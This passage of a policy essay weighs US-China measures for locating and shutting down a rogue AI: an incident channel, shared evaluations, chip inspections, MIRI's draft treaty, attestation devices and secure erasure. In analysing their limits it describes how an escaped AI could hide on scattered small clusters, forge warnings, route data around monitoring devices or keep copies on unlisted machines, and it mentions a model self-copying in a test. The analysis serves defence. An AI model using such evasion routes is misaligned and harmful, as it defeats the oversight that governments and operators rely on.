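| Proposal | Works on Ascend chips? | Works on smuggled Nvidia chips? | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes | Yes, once somebody finds the AI | Anything neither side notices or reports |
| Shared tests of models | Yes | Yes | Any amount, since the tests don't look for chips |
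| Declared and inspected sites | Yes | Only if owners declare them | Perhaps a million H100e in small rooms |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes | Only if owners hand them over | Small legal clusters, plus whatever owners conceal |
| Hardware checks | Yes, if Huawei cooperates or the device is separate | Only at declared sites | Every undeclared chip |

#### Incident channel

A warning channel could work soonest, because neither side would have to reveal where its chips are. It needs people on duty who understand the subject, a way to prove that a message is genuine, and an agreed list of what to report. Proving that messages are genuine matters more than it did for older hotlines, because a rogue AI could forge one that sent investigators to the wrong building or discredited the next real warning.

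Speakers at a session of the Shanghai conference proposed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model, according to Graylin and colleagues. The American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and rules to keep their ships from colliding, without agreeing on anything larger. An AI version would give the United States and China the same incident categories, reporting form and urgency thresholds, and each could keep its own laws.

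US-China hotlines have a poor record. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Sheehan has very low expectations of a hotline for AI. A cybersecurity channel between engineers might work better than one between ministers, because engineers could use it every week for ordinary intrusions and would know each other before a crisis.

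#### Shared tests

Shared tests could make a warning easier to believe, though they wouldn't find an escaped AI. If Chinese engineers had already seen a model copy itself in a test they helped design, they would have less reason to dismiss a report that a similar model had done so in Hohhot. Several of Graylin's Chinese contacts said unprompted that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sheehan thinks talks on testing deserve most of the effort, partly because Chinese companies test for extreme dangers much less than American companies do.

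Learning how to test for a dangerous ability can help a developer build it. Sheehan thinks the two sides could still share fairly general testing methods. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest technical exchange that would not cover export controls, open-source policy or access to American models.

China would also have to choose who does the testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills and a large testing platform, but Triolo sees little public evidence that it can legally demand a company's model before release. The laboratory also develops its own models, so competing developers may not want to hand theirs over.

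#### Declared and inspected sites

Each government could give the other a list of its AI data centres and let inspectors count the chips. Counting works for Ascend chips as well as Nvidia ones. The inspectors could also check whether each site can isolate a building quickly and whether staff answer the phone at night.

Chips left off the list are harder to find. Outsiders put China's stock at 3 to 5 million H100e, so Beijing could declare 4 million and hide another million without contradicting any published estimate. A million H100s would draw about 1.6 gigawatts including cooling, less than 0.2% of China's average electricity use, so national power statistics wouldn't reveal them.

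Hiding them in one place would be much more difficult. A single site with 100,000 H100s needs about 160 megawatts, nearly as much as Horinger's computers use, and satellites would probably spot its cooling equipment unless the owner built underground. Spread over rooms of 50 chips each, the same 100,000 would fill 2,000 rooms that look like any other server room. Suppose there are a million rooms where they might be. The chance that *n* random visits find at least one of the 2,000 is

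1 − (1 − 2,000/1,000,000)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 1,000 visits, the chance of finding at least one room is about 86%. Inspectors could therefore quite easily prove that somebody was cheating, but on average they would find only two rooms and miss nearly 2,000. Chips scattered like this couldn't train a new frontier model, though they could run about 4,000 copies of Kimi K3. Inspections are therefore much better at preventing secret training than at denying a rogue AI the chips it needs to run.

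Counting chips where they are made would help more. Nearly all Ascend dies come from a few factories, so inspectors at SMIC and Huawei could compare the number of dies produced with the number of chips at declared sites. If they missed 5% of an annual output of a million H100e, 50,000 H100e a year could go uncounted. Factory counts wouldn't cover chips already sold. For smuggled chips, Nvidia could supply the serial numbers it has lost track of, and Chinese owners could register the chips under an amnesty. Few owners would do so unless American prosecutors promised not to use the register to find the smugglers, a promise prosecutors would hate to make.

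#### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.), goes much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs, tracks chip production and moves AI chips into monitored facilities. Only clusters with up to the equivalent of 16 H100 chips could stay outside those facilities. Inspectors could visit suspicious sites, and the treaty would protect people who reported violations.

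Consolidation is the draft's most useful provision for finding a rogue AI. If every large cluster were in one of a few hundred known buildings, each government would know whom to contact, and the presence of an AI server anywhere else would be grounds for suspicion. The draft would apply to Ascend chips as fully as to Nvidia chips. Smuggled chips would be a problem mainly at the start, when their owners had to decide whether to give them up.

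The limit of 16 H100-equivalents was meant to stop unmonitored training, but it is too high to stop an AI from running, since 16 H100s can run two copies of GLM-5. If inspectors count only arithmetic speed, Nvidia's H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, so an owner could keep 106 of them, with enough memory for five copies of Kimi K3. Counting memory as well would close this loophole, but a limit low enough to exclude every capable model would also apply to thousands of universities and small companies.

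#### Hardware checks both sides could trust

American-controlled chips won't satisfy Beijing, as the quarrel over alleged back doors in the H20 showed, and Huawei's own assurances won't satisfy Washington. A separate device might be acceptable to both. Engineers from the two countries would build it together and put it on the network cables of a declared site. It would work roughly like this:

1. The device records a fingerprint of the data going in and out of each group of chips, without revealing the data itself.
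2. Inspectors pick some moments at random.
3. The owner supplies the program and inputs that the chips were using at those moments.
4. A sealed computer that both sides trust runs them again and checks that the results match the fingerprints.

If a rogue AI accounts for a thousandth of the recorded work, 3,000 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The sealed computer would need Ascend chips to check work done on Ascend chips, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. The device must also monitor every connection, and an AI that controlled the site's network might route its data around the device. Rerunning jobs this way would be slow and expensive at full scale, and no pair of rival governments has tried it yet.

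Another check, called proof of secure erasure, could be useful after a shutdown. An outside computer fills a machine's memory with random data, then sends queries that the machine can answer correctly only if it has kept all of that data, which leaves no room for a hidden model. Over a 100-gigabit connection, filling the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s takes about a minute, and filling 30 terabytes of disks takes around 40 minutes. A site could use this method on any make of chip to clean its machines before reconnecting them. It would not remove a copy from a machine that nobody had listed.

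### Would China let inspectors in?

Many Americans think this is hopeless. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only narrow talks combined with maximum pressure from export controls could change its mind. Some recent history supports this view. In 2021, after a first international mission to Wuhan, China rejected the World Health Organization's plan for further research into the origins of COVID-19, which included laboratory audits. Chinese officials would see a rogue AI emergency in much the same way, since foreigners would be asking to enter sensitive buildings to find out whether China was to blame.

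But China has accepted inspection when it had a good reason to. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors have since visited its chemical plants and other declared sites hundreds of times. For years it refused to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing national security. Congress then passed a law that would have delisted those companies from American exchanges. In 2022 Beijing let the inspectors work in Hong Kong, and they reported full access for the first time.

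The audit case is the strongest reply, because Beijing refused on principle, then changed its mind once refusing became damaging. It also suggests what a deal would need. The inspections had a narrow purpose, took place outside the mainland and gave China something it wanted. In AI, Chinese officials and companies most often ask Washington to take firms such as Alibaba and Tencent off its restriction lists, according to Graylin and colleagues. Graylin suggests removing a few less sensitive firms as a conditional trial that Washington could reverse.

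Data centres are more sensitive than accounts, and military ones would surely stay closed to inspectors. Inspecting the commercial sites would still cover most of the chips an escaped AI is likely to reach. McGuire would probably reply that trading away restrictions gives China real capability in return for promises. That objection is fair unless inspections begin before the restrictions are lifted, which would make it much weaker.

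### Would the United States accept the same rules?

Chinese experts have their own version of the objection. Several told Graylin they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. They can point to the American withdrawals from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Kimmel notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media accuse Washington of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

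The United States also dislikes being inspected. In 2001 it rejected a plan to verify the ban on biological weapons, partly because inspectors might learn the secrets of American companies. AI data centres hold far more valuable secrets, and the American pool is much larger than China's, so equal access would expose more on the American side. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Graylin thinks the US currently lacks the officials to carry out a technical arrangement and the political support to sustain it.

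Americans have nevertheless accepted intrusive inspections when their rival had to accept them too. Under the missile treaty, Soviet and later Russian inspectors kept watch outside a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, for 13 years, while Americans did the same at a Russian plant in Votkinsk. Both teams checked what left the plants and didn't need to learn how the rockets worked. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly count chips and check the network devices without seeing a model's weights.

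A full treaty would need approval from two thirds of the Senate, which is hard to imagine in 2026. The Incidents at Sea Agreement didn't need a Senate vote, and an incident channel with agreed categories and regular drills wouldn't either. Washington could offer to hold the first drill at an American cloud company and let Chinese engineers watch staff find a harmless test program and shut it down. This would reveal little about American models, and Beijing would then have to decide whether to hold the same drill at Horinger.
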